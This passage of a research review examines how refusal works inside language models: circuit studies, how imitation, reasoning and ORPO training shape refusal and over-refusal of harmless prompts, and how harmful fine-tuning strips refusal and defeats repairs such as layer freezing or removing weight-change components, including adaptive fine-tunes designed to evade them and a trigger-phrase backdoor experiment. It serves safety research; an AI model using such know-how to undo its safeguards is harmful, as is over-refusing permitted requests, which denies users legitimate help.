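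Other studies have found that several circuits can explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested all possible circuits in very small networks and found several that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Yavuz found something similar in larger models, using questions that require two facts. In one example, the model had to identify the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then name his enemy (Scar). Changing 12 neurons often made the model give the first answer instead of the second. Sometimes two groups with no neurons in common could each cause this switch.

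Such separate groups were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where its preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive. If it also holds for refusal, a base model that only slightly favours refusing would have many small circuits that can change its decision. Finding one would then be weak evidence of how the model normally decides.

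A better test would be to run the same optimisation with a different target, such as answering every harmful request with a weather forecast. If an equally small circuit could produce the forecasts, the method would be creating the behaviour. If refusal needed far fewer units than the forecast, or much less optimisation, the base model probably already had much of the refusal circuit.

### Does the isolated circuit refuse everything?

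A circuit that refuses 100% of harmful requests may refuse every other request too. *SafeEvo* trained its masks only on harmful prompts and doesn't report how the isolated circuit responds to harmless ones. The objective doesn't reward answering harmless prompts, so a circuit that refused everything would satisfy the first term perfectly. The intact Llama model is selective, refusing only 0.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

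If the circuit does refuse everything, it performs only the last of the three steps in a refusal, writing the response. This would show that a base model contains the parts needed to write an apology, which isn't surprising given how much human text it was trained on, but not that it links harm to refusal. The selective refusals that Kissane and colleagues found in intact base models are better evidence of that link.

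*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on aligned models, and its safety experiment leaves the same gap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. A separate small circuit, run without the rest of the model, had an attack success rate of 0%. Yu and colleagues interpret this as near-perfect refusal, but a circuit that wrote nonsense would also score 0%. In another of their experiments, a low attack success rate came from a collapsed model. *SafeEvo* provides better evidence of refusal because it counts explicit refusals.

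The same paper includes a more informative test for a different behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained a model to refuse whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, then isolated a circuit for that refusal. They used prompts with and without the phrase in both the optimisation and the test. The circuit refused every prompt with the phrase and almost none without it. A small circuit can therefore respond selectively, and the same design would work for safety, with harmful and harmless requests as the two kinds of prompt.

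### Following the circuit through training

*SafeEvo* also tracked the refusal circuit while supervised safety fine-tuning turned base Llama-3-8B into an aligned model. At each checkpoint, the researchers extracted a new circuit, starting from the previous checkpoint's circuit. Successive circuits shared about 99% of their units at first (an overlap score of 0.98) and about 88% after 20 checkpoints (0.78). The base model's circuit shared about three quarters of its units with circuits from several checkpoints later (about 0.60).

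The researchers conclude that the circuit changes gradually during alignment, and use this to motivate a method that restricts safety training to the circuit. But the high overlaps don't show that the model keeps using the same units. Each search started from the previous result, which favours a similar one, and independent searches of a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26. The decline is also ambiguous, because repeated optimisation can change which units are selected even if the model stays the same. Researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the chain of searches on an unchanged model and measuring how much the selected circuit changes.

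## Training the same base model by different methods

To find out which part of training changes refusal, researchers train copies of one base model in different ways and then examine each copy. Comparing a base model with its released chat version can't show this, because developers change the data, the objective and much else at once. The controlled experiments show that the training method affects which components influence refusal. Few of them directly measure how the model represents harm, so it is harder to tell whether the method affects that too.

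### Three objectives and three base models

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways, producing nine models. The first method was imitation, or ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second was imitation with reasoning, where each training answer began by explaining why the request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

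Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed the method to correct a weakness of imitation. They fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers from a set of pairs, and the probability of the rejected answers rose as well. Imitation rewards the tokens of the good answer but doesn't directly penalise the bad one, which often resembles it in style. ORPO adds a penalty based on the odds of each answer:

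$$\text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and *P* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If *P* is 0.6 for a refusal and 0.3 for a harmful answer, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, their ratio is 3.5, and the penalty before weighting is 0.25. If training lowers *P* for the harmful answer to 0.1, the ratio rises to 13.5 and the penalty falls to 0.07, while the imitation term stays the same. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the model, so it can train a base model in a single stage.

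The methods used partly different training data. Both kinds of imitation used 16,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the BeaverTails prompts with answers from the original dataset, which gave 11,179 examples and apparently left out the Alpaca instructions. With the listed batch size and three epochs, training took about 260 weight updates for ORPO and about 470 for imitation. The reasoning data also had an explicit verdict from GPT-4o on each request, including the harmless ones.

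### Safer answers and refused harmless requests

The table gives attack success rates on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
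| | Imitation | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Imitation | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Imitation | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

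ORPO gave the lowest attack success in every model. In Gemma, it reduced attack success on StrongREJECT to 0.0%, but over-refusal was 31.6%, which would be a serious problem in practice. Plain imitation over-refused more than ORPO in all three models and stopped fewer attacks, so over-refusal isn't specific to preference training. Reasoning helped most clearly in Gemma, where over-refusal was only 0.8%.

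The unequal data could explain part of ORPO's advantage. But *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six objectives on identical data, in models being adapted to particular domains, and also found ORPO the least vulnerable. Imitation and DPO were the most vulnerable. The DPO training included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so showing a model what to avoid doesn't by itself explain ORPO's result.

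### Directions and components

To see what had changed inside the models, Nguyen and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three model families, the imitation and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-training direction. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the imitation and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

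The size of the difference, relative to the activations, varied between training methods in a similar way. Under imitation and ORPO, it peaked in the layers from 22 onwards in Llama and Qwen, then declined. Under reasoning training, it rose gradually through the network. Gemma was an exception under ORPO because its largest values were in late layers.

The researchers then patched activations from the harmless prompts into the harmful runs. They tested MLP blocks and attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. Components with positive effects support refusal, and those with negative effects oppose it.

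| Model | Imitation | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | Head 25: −0.20; MLP in layer 31: +0.90 | Head 25: −0.15; effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All components between +0.24 and +0.47 | MLP in layer 39: −0.44; MLP in layer 37: +0.25; heads between −0.09 and +0.08 | All components between +0.24 and +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Upper MLPs support refusal | MLP in layer 31: −0.36 | MLP in layer 32: +0.48; strongest head: +0.19 |

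In the Llama model trained by imitation, the strongest component was therefore a head that opposed refusal. This head was weaker under the other two methods, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why those models resisted attacks better.

The head may not have changed, because these effects are normalised by the gap between the refusal scores on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that patching the head always raises the refusal score by 1, and that the gap is 3 under imitation, 5 with reasoning and 6.7 under ORPO. The normalised effects would then be −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15, as observed. Better-trained models probably distinguish the prompts more sharply, so the smaller effects don't show that the head became weaker.

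The +0.90 for Llama's layer 31 MLP is harder to dismiss, since patching that one block moved the model nine tenths of the way to its score on harmless prompts. But layer 31 is the last layer, and its output goes almost directly into the choice of the next word. The result shows that reasoning training changed how the model turns information into an opening word, but it is little evidence of where the model recognises harm.

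Nguyen and colleagues argue that reasoning training creates a distinct kind of circuit, dominated by MLPs, in all three families, but the dominant MLP supports refusal in Llama and opposes it in Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen also wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Llama often refused direct harmful requests without doing so. The models were therefore about to write different things at the end of the prompt, and the researchers had to remove the reasoning from Gemma's and Qwen's outputs to identify refusals. This difference in format may explain some of the apparent difference in circuits, but it can't explain all of it, because the reasoning direction was also distinct in Llama.

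Gemma's even spread under imitation and ORPO needs a similar check. If every tested component moves the score by at least a quarter of the gap, the effects can't be additive, so the components' functions probably overlap. The patching code might also have shifted all the results by a similar amount. Copying each component's own activation back into the same run would test this, since it shouldn't change the score at all.

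The researchers patched components only in the fine-tuned models, so the results show that the three methods led to different causal effects from the same starting point, but not what any component did in the base model. The researchers take the positive effects of patching the first layer as a sign that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm. This is weak evidence, because first-layer activations mostly carry the words of the prompt, and copying them partly replaces one prompt with the other.

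### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues also steered the models towards refusal at two sets of layers. Using Wu and colleagues' terms, they called the layers where the direction was largest "recognition" layers and the layers where patching had the largest effect "execution" layers. The table shows how the results changed as steering strength rose from 0 to 20, on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 multiple-choice MMLU questions.

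| Model and training | Layers | Attack success (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, imitation | Recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| | Execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, with reasoning | Recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| | Execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, imitation | Recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| | Execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
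| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| | Execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

Steering at recognition layers usually reduced attack success more. This fits the idea that strengthening a judgement of harm works better than pushing directly for a refusal, but layer depth is a simpler possible explanation. Gemma's recognition layers came earlier, so more layers could amplify the change. Activations also grow with depth, so the same push is relatively smaller in later layers. In Qwen, MMLU accuracy fell to near the 25% expected from guessing when attack success fell the most, so part of the apparent safety gain may have been a loss of ability.

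Steering badly degraded Llama's performance. After imitation training, its MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at strength 5 and to zero at strength 10. Steering single attention heads also failed. Llama repeated the letter "I" at strength 20, and in one example it only repeated the question at strength 0, when the intervention should have had no effect. The Qwen ORPO rows show a similar problem, with unsteered MMLU scores of 49.5% and 57.0% for the same model, so small differences between these single runs are unreliable.

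### Does the three-way trade-off hold?

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose a "safety alignment trilemma". They want a safety method to have three properties, and conclude that none of the methods they tested had them all:

- Refusal is distributed, so it doesn't depend on a few components or one type of component.
- Safety is separable from ability, so steering the model towards safety doesn't make it less capable.
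- Safety behaviour is correctable through small, local edits.

Training Llama by imitation produced a concentrated circuit. Steering could partly correct models trained to reason, but these models wrote more text for each answer. Training with ORPO led to over-refusal, which the researchers count as a failure of separability.

These verdicts don't always follow the definitions. Extra text is a drawback but not one of the three properties, and over-refusal is different from losing ability under steering. Gemma trained with ORPO had a widely spread circuit, and steering it towards refusal left its MMLU accuracy at 45% to 47%, so it seems to meet the first two conditions as stated. It was also partly correctable, since steering away from refusal at whole layers cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. It failed the third condition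 because steering a single head did not help.

The first and third conditions also conflict almost by definition, because if many components can each maintain refusal, changing one of them will usually do little. A trade-off between the conditions is plausible, but it may reflect redundancy more than safety training. Results from nine models trained by three methods can show only that these methods did not meet the target, not that every method must fail to.

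It is also uncertain how far the circuit findings extend, because the experiment used only one model size per family, between 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the rankings of components were unstable in some models. The researchers redrew the prompt pairs 1,000 times and scored how well the new rankings matched the original, with 1 being a perfect match. Gemma averaged 0.93 with reasoning, but 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. The low scores would be expected if Gemma's components have similar effects, so they don't count against the even spread, but they do make any claim about Gemma's most important component doubtful. Llama under ORPO scored 0.63, and the three Qwen models scored 0.79 to 0.90. The run-to-run flips in one Gemma checkpoint add more noise.

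The weakest part of the argument is the link between circuits and attacks. After imitation training, attacks on Llama succeeded 65% of the time with role-play framing and 56.7% of the time with prompts demanding a cheerful opening. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such weaknesses in Llama and Gemma to reliance on attention heads, which respond to wording. But they also describe Gemma's circuit after imitation training as evenly spread, much like its circuit after ORPO. Gemma's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 31.0% after imitation training and 0.0% after ORPO, so the measured circuit can't explain the difference.

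Qwen's weakness to encoded text seems to predate fine-tuning. Its base model already gave harmful answers to more than 70% of such prompts, and fine-tuning reduced the problem without removing it. If head 25 causes Llama's vulnerability, weakening that head and repeating the attacks should lower their success rate. The researchers intervened on the head, but the model's output broke down before they could measure this reliably.

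### The share and repetitiveness of safety data

ORPO's data apparently consisted entirely of safety prompts, which made up a fifth of the imitation data. This difference could affect how often the models refuse harmless requests. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples, replacing more and more of the ordinary instructions with safety examples. They report that false refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data.

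If the same pattern held for ORPO, its data should have increased over-refusal. ORPO training still produced less over-refusal than imitation, which makes it more likely that the objective itself helped. It is harder to tell whether ORPO's greater resistance to attacks came from the objective or the data.

Liu and colleagues attribute false refusals to the repetitiveness of the refusals in safety training data. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-token sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. They argue that training on such text concentrates the variance of the model's activations in a few directions, and that this leads to the false refusals.

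The evidence for that mechanism is confusing. The 63% reported for the model with no safety data is implausibly high for an ordinary over-refusal rate, and the paper defines the measure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which is a different quantity. The score it reports alongside false refusals compares one main direction of variation in each model with the corresponding direction in the model with no safety data, so it doesn't measure concentration. The score fell from 1.0 to 0.85 at a 40% safety share and to 0.75 at 100%, which shows that the direction rotated. Both measures changed as the safety share rose, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

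The proposed remedy adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues say that their extra loss term penalises concentration, but the formula they print amounts to

$$\text{extra loss} = -\,\frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_d}$$

where each *v* is the variance along one main direction, from largest to smallest, and the fraction is the share that falls in the top *k* directions. If that share rises from 60% to 80%, the loss falls from −0.6 to −0.8, so training would encourage concentration. With this term, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered rose from 51% to 86%. If the formula is right, concentrated variance can't be the cause of false refusals in the way the abstract claims. The rise in false refusals with more safety data is easier to accept than the explanation, and it says nothing directly about whether the model judged the prompts harmful.

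### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful prompts fixed and changed the answers. A typical refusal contains a stock statement, such as an apology, followed by a reason, and the safety answers had the statement, the reason or both. An answer with only a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, still counts as a refusal because it withholds the help.

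The results for Llama-3.1-8B are the percentages of prompts the model answered. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, and MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, contains harmful prompts.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Statement after the reason | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
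| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the statement greatly reduced over-refusal and barely changed the response to harmful requests. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts refused, while the one trained only on reasons gave instructions. The same pattern appeared in Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. It fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose reasoning-trained models gave the reason before refusing and over-refused less than models trained by plain imitation.

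Using the same opening for every safety response seems to cause much of the over-refusal, whatever the opening says. When Kim and Kim began every safety reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%, still well below 71%. With a fixed opening, the model chooses between two kinds of answer in its first few tokens, and a single alarming word in the prompt may be enough to determine which it gives.

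In a further test that supports this, the researchers added the refusal statement only to examples containing one chosen word, such as "shoot", and gave only reasons for the rest. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", compared with 88% when trained without any statements. When the statements were added to examples containing one of the other words instead, it answered 88% to 90%. The effect was less clear for "money". Answers fell from 60% to 36% when the statements were added to "money" examples, but they also fell to 42% when the statements were added to examples containing other words. Each percentage is based on 50 prompts.

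### Do reasons change the judgement of harm?

Some evidence suggests that the training method might affect how a model represents harm. Kim and Kim masked the words of a prompt one at a time and measured the effect on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response. By their own manual count, meaningful words had the most influence in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts after training on reasons alone, but in only 7 after training on statements and reasons. Reasons that named the requested act also worked better than general ones, as one would expect if the model learned to connect particular acts with particular harms.

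The same results could arise if both models represented harm equally well but only one used that information before choosing its opening. Length doesn't explain the difference, since a single sentence of reasoning, about as long as a refusal statement, gave most of the benefit. But the researchers found a similar benefit without any fine-tuning when they put a few example answers in the base model's prompt. Llama answered 81% of the XSTest prompts when the safety examples gave only reasons, compared with 52% when they also contained refusal statements. The weights were identical in both cases, so the base model must already have contained much of what it needed to tell these prompts apart. This favours the new-role hypothesis over rebuilding.

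Having a model write out reasons before it answers is also different from training it on reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in reasoning models the first token of the reasoning already strongly encodes the decision to refuse or comply, and later deliberation has limited influence on it. Kim and Kim added a cue to think step by step before answering, and it didn't close the gap between their models. If reasons help, they probably help mostly by changing what the model learns in training.

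Neither Kim and Kim nor Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to compare how well their models distinguish harm from alarming wording. Researchers could do this with matched harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from the end of the instruction, before the model prepares its answer. If training on reasons improves the model's judgement of harm, probes should separate the pairs better than they do after training on statements. If it changes only the response, probes should separate the pairs about equally well after either kind of training, and should classify the balloon request as harmless in both models even though one refuses it.

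Ideally, the models would refuse harmful requests equally often, so that differences in behaviour didn't confound the comparison. *DANGERLENS* (2026) uses a similar design for a related question. It exposes one of two copies of a model to harmful examples, gives both the same safety training, and tests whether copies with matched refusals still differ in their internal access to hazardous concepts.

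## Fine-tuning an aligned model again: what is lost and what remains

Harmful fine-tuning could stop an aligned model from refusing by damaging any of three steps: recognising harm, deciding to refuse or writing the refusal. In 2024, *No Two Devils Alike* compared two fine-tunes that made a model comply with harmful requests and found that they damaged different steps, so loss of refusal has no single mechanism.

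### Two fine-tunes, two kinds of damage

Leong and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They gave the other a new identity and taught it to introduce itself at the start of each response, which they call identity shifting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of the responses to harmful requests rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 in both copies. The internal effects were less alike:

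| Measurement | Harmful examples | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe from the original model | Works in the middle layers, much worse above layer 19 | Works about as well as before |
| Average fall in the logits of suppressed first words, mostly refusal openings | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Continuing a refusal supplied by the researchers | Often turns unsafe | Turns unsafe more often |

The first row has two possible explanations. Training on harmful examples may have damaged the recognition of harm in the upper layers, or it may have removed the refusal signal while harm was still readable along another direction. Either change could lower the score, because the probe used the original model's difference in means at the last prompt token, where harm and refusal coincide. Leong and colleagues' component analysis fits the second explanation, since MLPs in roughly the same layers, 18 to 23,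 had started to suppress refusal words. Zhao and colleagues measured harm at an earlier token and found that it hardly changed after harmful fine-tuning.

Identity shifting left the probe's performance intact, so it must have damaged a step that comes after the model recognizes harm. A repair described in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* supports this. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on identity-shifting data raised its harmful response rate from 0% to 96%. Adding back a component extracted from the original chat model then restored safe responses without further training. This component adjusts only the final choice of tokens, so it can only work if the model's last layers still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

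### A harm signal with the wrong threshold

The most detailed study of what survives fine-tuning is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, from October 2026. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three runs at each setting. They mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. After training on 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful test prompts, compared with 91% to 100% before.

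When applied to the models damaged by further fine-tuning, probes trained on the original models still usually scored harmful prompts above harmless ones (AUROC 0.750 to 0.995), but their original thresholds often failed to separate the two.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the probe classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is above 0, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 4:

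| Prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 3 | −1 |
| Harmful B | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful C | 1 | −3 |
| Harmless D | −1 | −5 |
| Harmless E | −2 | −6 |
| Harmless F | −3 | −7 |

Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1 both times. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% because all six scores are now below the threshold of 0. Moving the threshold to −4 would restore accuracy to 100%.

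At some layers of the Tülu and OLMo models, the old threshold evidently classified nearly every prompt as harmless. Lee and colleagues tried to correct this using only harmless prompts, setting a new threshold so that 95% of them scored below it. Accuracy improved in many cases but fell in a few, and it still ranged from 45% to 97%. The damage therefore did more than shift all the scores equally.

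The AUROC range is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested the damaged models on the same prompts they had used to train the probes. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.813, so at its weakest the surviving signal was only slightly better than vocabulary alone.

The aligned models had scored only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than their base models at matching layers, so a model could lose everything safety fine-tuning had added and still rank the prompts well. Even a strong surviving signal would therefore be weak evidence that the effects of safety training remain. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving signal is a property of the pretrained representation.

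This fits the new-role hypothesis but doesn't rule out some rebuilding. If safety fine-tuning improved the representation by 0.04, a later loss of that improvement would be hard to detect with an old probe, because its scores vary by far more. Training new probes on each damaged model and testing them on new prompts would give a fairer comparison with the base models.

### Restoring refusal with the original activations

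Lee and colleagues tested whether the damaged models could still refuse by running each one alongside its original on the same text. At one layer, they replaced all the damaged model's activations with the original's, repeating this for every new token of the response. The layers above kept their damaged weights.

Refusal returned abruptly as the researchers patched deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Patching layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, and layer 18 on 90% to 93%, close to the original model's rate. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest layer tested where patching restores at least half as many refusals as patching the last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the average transition depth was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In all six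 models, it was deeper than after fine-tuning on the smallest number of examples that ended refusals.

A large patch might trigger a refusal just by disrupting the model, so the researchers also copied activations from other prompts. These are the refusal rates for Llama:

| Source of the original model's activations | Patch at layer 18 | Patch at layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 90–95% | 93–95% |
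| Another harmful prompt | 47–55% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 0–7% | 0% |

Activations from harmless prompts had almost no effect, which rules out simple disruption as the explanation. At layer 27, activations from any harmful prompt worked equally well, as if they carried a general signal to refuse. At layer 18, they worked much better when they came from the same request, so the upper layers probably received information about the request from layer 18, not just a decision to refuse.

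The damaged model's upper layers could therefore still produce refusals if the lower layers supplied the right activations. The important damage could have occurred anywhere in layers 0 to 15, not just at the transition depth, because a patch at layer 15 replaces everything those layers have computed.

The missing information was not always a single direction, either. When Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to the damaged Llama model, the refusal rate reached at most 37%. They also tried restoring only the main direction of the difference between the original and damaged activations. This recovered nearly as many refusals as the full patch in OLMo-2-13B, but few or none in Llama at most of the layers tested.

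### Why freezing those layers doesn't preserve refusal

Training Llama on 100 harmful examples left refusal near zero even when layers 0 to 17, which include the transition at layer 15, were frozen. Freezing these layers would be expected to protect refusal if the damage lay below the transition depth.

A simplified model of refusal shows why. Suppose the lower layers produce a harm signal *h*, the upper layers multiply it by a weight *u*, and the model refuses when the result is large:

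$$r = u \times h$$

Training can bring *r* to zero through either factor:

| Model | *h* | *u* | Refusal score *r* | *r* after restoring the original *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers free | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned, lower layers frozen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching the second model correctly shows that changes in its lower layers caused the loss of refusal, but only in that fine-tune. When those layers can't change, training produces the same behaviour by changing the upper ones. The upper layers also changed in the unrestricted fine-tune, but once the patch restored the original activations, those changes alone weren't enough to stop the model from refusing.

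The transition depth moved as this account predicts. In the table, each range covers three training runs, and "unsafe" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition without freezing | Transition with freezing | Refusal with freezing | Unsafe without freezing | Unsafe with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 15 | 27–28 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
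| Tülu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 15 | 17 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 15–18 | 18 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 19 | 22–23 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 31 | 35–40 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 36–40 | 43 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The evidence that the damage moved is much stronger for Llama than for the other models. Llama's transition rose by 12 or 13 layers, and Lee and colleagues tested several freezing boundaries. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, the transition stayed at layer 15, so it doesn't always sit just above the frozen layers. In OLMo-2-7B and Yi, some of the original transitions were already above the frozen layers, so the small shifts in those models are harder to interpret.

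As the last two columns show, freezing the lower layers restored almost no explicit refusals, but it made the responses less harmful in every model. Freezing the same number of upper layers had much less effect. Across the six models, the share of responses that were safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. About two thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". The lower layers' information about harm evidently still influenced some responses, although the models had lost their usual way of refusing.

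Freezing worked much better when there were few harmful examples. With five, the partly frozen Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts, compared with at most 5% when all layers could change. Protection was still good at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. With 25 examples, freezing still kept refusal at 95% to 98% in OLMo-2-7B but gave only partial protection in Tülu and Qwen.

The researchers also tested sets of 100 examples that were mostly ordinary but included some harmful ones. With 5% harmful data, the frozen Llama model refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts and still learned the ordinary task. With 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. A company could therefore use freezing to limit the effect of a few harmful examples that accidentally got into its data. But 5% of 100 is only five examples, about as many as freezing could withstand when all the data was harmful, so 5%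 of a much larger dataset might be too many.

### Removing the largest part of the weight change

Another possible repair removes part of the weight change after fine-tuning. A singular value decomposition splits the change to each weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction *v*, writes to one output direction *u*, and has strength *s*. If most of the effect of harmful fine-tuning is in the first pieces, removing them might restore refusal and keep the rest of the training.

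Lee and colleagues tested four models after short fine-tunes that changed only the attention layers. When they removed the two largest components of the change to each matrix, refusal rates returned to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random components never brought the rate above 26%. However, this control removed a smaller part of the change, so it doesn't prove that the specific directions mattered.

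The repair was sensitive to ordinary training choices. In Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only fine-tune, but 74% when training also changed the MLPs, and 35% when this broader training ran for eight passes through the data instead of three. Longer training didn't spread the change more widely. After one pass, the two largest pieces held about 50% of its squared size, and after eight they held 60%. But the whole change had also grown more than threefold, from 0.202 to 0.697. The part left after removing the two pieces therefore grew from roughly

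$$0.202 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.504} \approx 0.14 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.697 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.605} \approx 0.44$$

That remainder may have become large enough to suppress refusal by itself. When the researchers designed a harmful fine-tune knowing about this repair, removing the two pieces restored no refusals.

From these failures, Lee and colleagues derive five checks for a defence based on locating refusal or its damage:

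- Test it against someone who knows how it works.
- Report the range of harmful data over which it holds, since success with five examples says little about 100.
- Measure its effect on harmless prompts. Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model raised refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
- Compare it with a matched control. In some tests, a repair that filtered the weight change through directions from the original alignment did no better than shrinking the change by the same amount.
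- Give the defender a way to tell when it has failed. A detector based on how evenly the weight change was spread flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and ten of the eleven it missed came from ordinary fine-tunes.

These checks matter for claims about mechanism as well as for safeguards. Patching can show where one fine-tune interrupted refusal, but predicting what another fine-tune will do requires knowing which other parts of the model could produce the same behaviour.

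### The case for freezing a few critical units

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about freezing. They start from a model that can already carry out harmful requests, and so must have the relevant knowledge. They hypothesize that safety fine-tuning teaches this model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Because the choice has only two outcomes, they expect a small part of the model to be enough to make it.

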